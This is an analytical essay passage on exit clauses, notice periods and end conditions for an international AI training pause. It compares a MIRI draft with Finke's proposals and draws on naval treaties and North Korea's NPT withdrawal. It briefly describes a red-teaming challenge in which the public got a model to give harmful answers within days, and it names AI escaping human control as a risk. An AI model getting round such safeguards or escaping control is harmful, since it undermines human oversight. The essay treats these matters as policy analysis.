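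The suspicion was correct. In November 1937, Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns. If the parties had insisted on proof, they would have kept to smaller ships while Japan secretly built the largest battleship in history. But Japan's silence would have looked much the same if it had only wanted to keep ordinary designs private.

### A trigger for an AI escalator clause

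An AI version would need a trigger that outsiders don't set off by accident. A training run above the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would be a poor trigger, because an outsider could exceed the cap by reproducing a model from 2025. A better trigger would release the parties only if an outsider trained a model about as capable as the best ones the parties already had, or assembled enough chips to do so. The parties would have to rely on intelligence agencies to detect a secret project.

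Some invented numbers show how weak that evidence could be. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a particular outsider has a dangerous secret project. Intelligence agencies would raise the alarm about 80% of real projects, and would mistakenly raise it about 10% of outsiders that had none. The chance that an alarm is correct is then

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30

so about seven alarms in ten would be false. If the clause required alarms from two equally accurate agencies working independently, the chance would rise to about 77%. But the parties would then miss 36% of real projects instead of 20%, and agencies that shared an informant would gain much less from agreeing.

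The 1930 wording would make false alarms more harmful, because it let each party judge the threat to itself. The most nervous government could release everyone from the pause, and so could one that simply wanted to resume training. Its rivals would then train larger models too, and an outsider that had been doing nothing would have a good reason to start. Navies needed years to build a battleship, which left time to discover a mistake, but a developer with enough chips can exceed 10²⁴ FLOP within days, and its researchers can't unlearn what they discover. The time to respond may also shrink during a long pause, which would tempt governments to act on weaker evidence.

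The MIRI draft relies on stopping the outsider rather than on an escalator clause, since MIRI doesn't think a lead would protect anyone. Governments that disagree have more reason to want an escalator clause, and they could copy the 1936 rule on guns by agreeing on the higher limit beforehand. For example, verified evidence might raise the cap to 10²⁵ FLOP for six months while inspections continued. The old cap would then return unless the parties renewed the increase. An outsider's refusal to answer questions could justify closer surveillance or a chip embargo, but shouldn't be enough to raise the cap.

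### Twelve months' notice or four

Article XV of the MIRI draft lets a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. This wording is common in arms treaties, and it lets the state that wants to leave judge whether the condition is met. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. President Bush said the treaty hindered defence against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles, so the threats he cited came largely from actors outside the treaty, which was between Washington and Moscow.

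Article XV requires 12 months' notice to withdraw, compared with 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention and six months in the test ban treaty, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty CTBT* (2026). During that year, the departing state must give up every chip cluster large enough to need monitoring, along with its advanced chipmaking equipment. It can move them abroad to a place the Executive Council approves or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. They want leaving to be hard because one departure could prompt others. A state that has left could still face sabotage or force if it worked towards superintelligence.

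Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice for leaving and doesn't ask for any chips. In Finke's scenario, China and the NATO countries have agreed to limit the size of training runs, and an outsider that was far behind acquires enough chips for a run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. Finke wants the parties to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of the outsider. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but one company completed a frontier facility in about four, so Finke chooses four. This is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements.

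The figure depends heavily on the cap. Finke assumes a limit near what a single American data centre contributes to a frontier training run today. Under the MIRI draft's much lower cap, an outsider would need only about a thousand H100s for a month. It could perhaps install them in an existing building within weeks, so by the same reasoning even four months would be too long. Finke notes that construction times could fall if the agreement restricted smaller data centres, and that good chip monitoring could warn parties earlier.

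Finke's notice period lets a worried party leave before an outsider overtakes it, while MIRI's gives the remaining parties time to make sure the one leaving isn't dangerous.

### How North Korea left

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In early 1993 the IAEA, acting on intelligence about undeclared plutonium, demanded a special inspection. In March North Korea responded by giving the three months' notice of withdrawal that the NPT requires, then suspended it one day before it took effect. In January 2003, after expelling the inspectors, it revived the old notice and announced that it would be out the next day, citing hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution. Finke notes that many states, including the United States, don't recognise the withdrawal and consider North Korea in violation of the treaty. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

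Article XV would have required North Korea to give up its reactor and plutonium plant before leaving, but North Korea left in order to use them. A state in that position would probably ignore the clause and keep its chips. The clause could still serve as a warning, because a refusal early in the year would give the other states months to respond. But Article XV sets no timetable within the year, so a state could promise to hand everything over in the last week. Requiring it to surrender half the chips within 90 days would show sooner whether it intended to comply.

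Under Finke's clause, a similar state could legally keep its chips and spend the four months preparing a training run for the day it left. The other parties could use the time to negotiate or to cut off supplies. Talks during the notice period in 1993 persuaded North Korea to stay for a while, so even a short period can help. But no notice period helps against a state that ignores it, as North Korea did ten years later. Neither proposal covers a suspended notice. The parties could easily fix that by treating a suspended notice as void, so that a state that changed its mind again would have to restart the notice period.

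A superpower would be even harder to hold to Article XV. If the United States gave notice, it would have to export or destroy most of the world's AI computing power, including the chips that run everyday services. It would keep its seat on the Executive Council during the notice year, so it could veto any plan for where the chips should go. The clause comes close to forbidding the United States and China from withdrawing. Finke warns that a state with no acceptable way to leave is more likely to break an agreement, and such terms could also discourage states from joining.

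Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that wouldn't depend on the departing state's cooperation. The United States and China could install switches that let either permanently disable the other's chips. New chips could need regular approval from several parties to keep working, or the parties could put important data centres in third countries. Under any of these, a state that announced its departure at a day's notice, as North Korea did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, could still lose the use of its chips. But each government would have to let a rival turn off a large part of its economy, and much of the hardware still needs development.

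### Deciding when the pause is over

None of the treaties that Finke surveyed lists conditions that would show its purpose had been achieved and end it. They mostly deal with states that want to leave early. Finke proposes to judge possible conditions for relaxing a pause by four criteria, in this order of importance:

- accuracy, meaning whether the condition tracks the real danger even when companies try to game it
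- sovereignty, meaning how much freedom states keep
- verifiability, meaning whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met
- precedent in earlier treaties

| Condition for relaxing the pause | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
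| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Parties specify the condition later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

These are qualitative judgements, and some are debatable. For instance, Finke points out that somebody who wanted the pause to continue could cause incidents on purpose. A condition requiring a particular state to join a global project would let that state keep everyone else under the pause, much as each of the 44 states can block the test ban treaty.

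Progress in safety is the most accurate condition for lifting the pause, but nobody knows how to define enough progress. One possible test is to pay people to trick a capable model into producing harmful output, and relax the limits if they fail. Finke cites an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours on one system, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days, so a pause that ended after the first result would have ended too early.

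Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for gradually raising the limit. These would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe damage to society, and AI that escapes human control. The parties would have to accept the conditions, so the organisation couldn't impose ones that were too strict or too lax. If the parties couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

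Finke doesn't specify what happens if they can't agree on that either. Since the agreement has a fixed term, it would presumably lapse, so one government could end the pause by refusing to extend it. Under the MIRI draft, the limits stay in place by default, so one superpower could prolong the pause indefinitely by refusing to relax them. Finke acknowledges that a fixed end date could also let developers prepare to expand quickly. They might buy chips during the pause, for example, and begin a large run the morning after it ends.

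### When an outsider changes the circumstances

A party that couldn't wait for a notice period to end might turn to Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The article lets a state leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties didn't foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. Finke finds it hard to predict what would qualify under an AI agreement, but suggests one likely case is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the parties.

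The argument would be harder to make under the MIRI draft, which includes rules for attacking dangerous AI projects run by non-parties. A government that had signed it could hardly claim that it hadn't foreseen such a project. It would have a better case if it hadn't foreseen the outsider's method, such as a way to build frontier AI without the kind of chips that the parties were tracking.

The government would also have to show that its obligations had changed. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP requires the same restraint whether or not an outsider is ahead, although obeying it may be much more dangerous if one is. In a 1973 fishing dispute between Britain and Iceland, the International Court of Justice held that a change must make the obligation "something essentially different" from what the state accepted. In 1997, Hungary cited the end of communism and new environmental findings to justify abandoning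 a treaty on building dams on the Danube, and the court held that a plea of changed circumstances should succeed only in exceptional cases.

A state can't rely on a change that it caused by breaking the treaty. If American officials had let a company help the outsider, for example, the United States would have a weak case. A state must also give the others three months to object, except in cases of special urgency. That is still much faster than Article XV, so a frightened government would have a reason to try it.

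The parties could make the outcome easier to predict by stating in the treaty that they consent only while no outsider can match their best models. This would help establish that condition as an essential basis of their consent, but it would also make it look as if they had foreseen an outsider catching up. If they want a right to leave when that happens, an exit clause with its own standard of evidence and notice period would be better.
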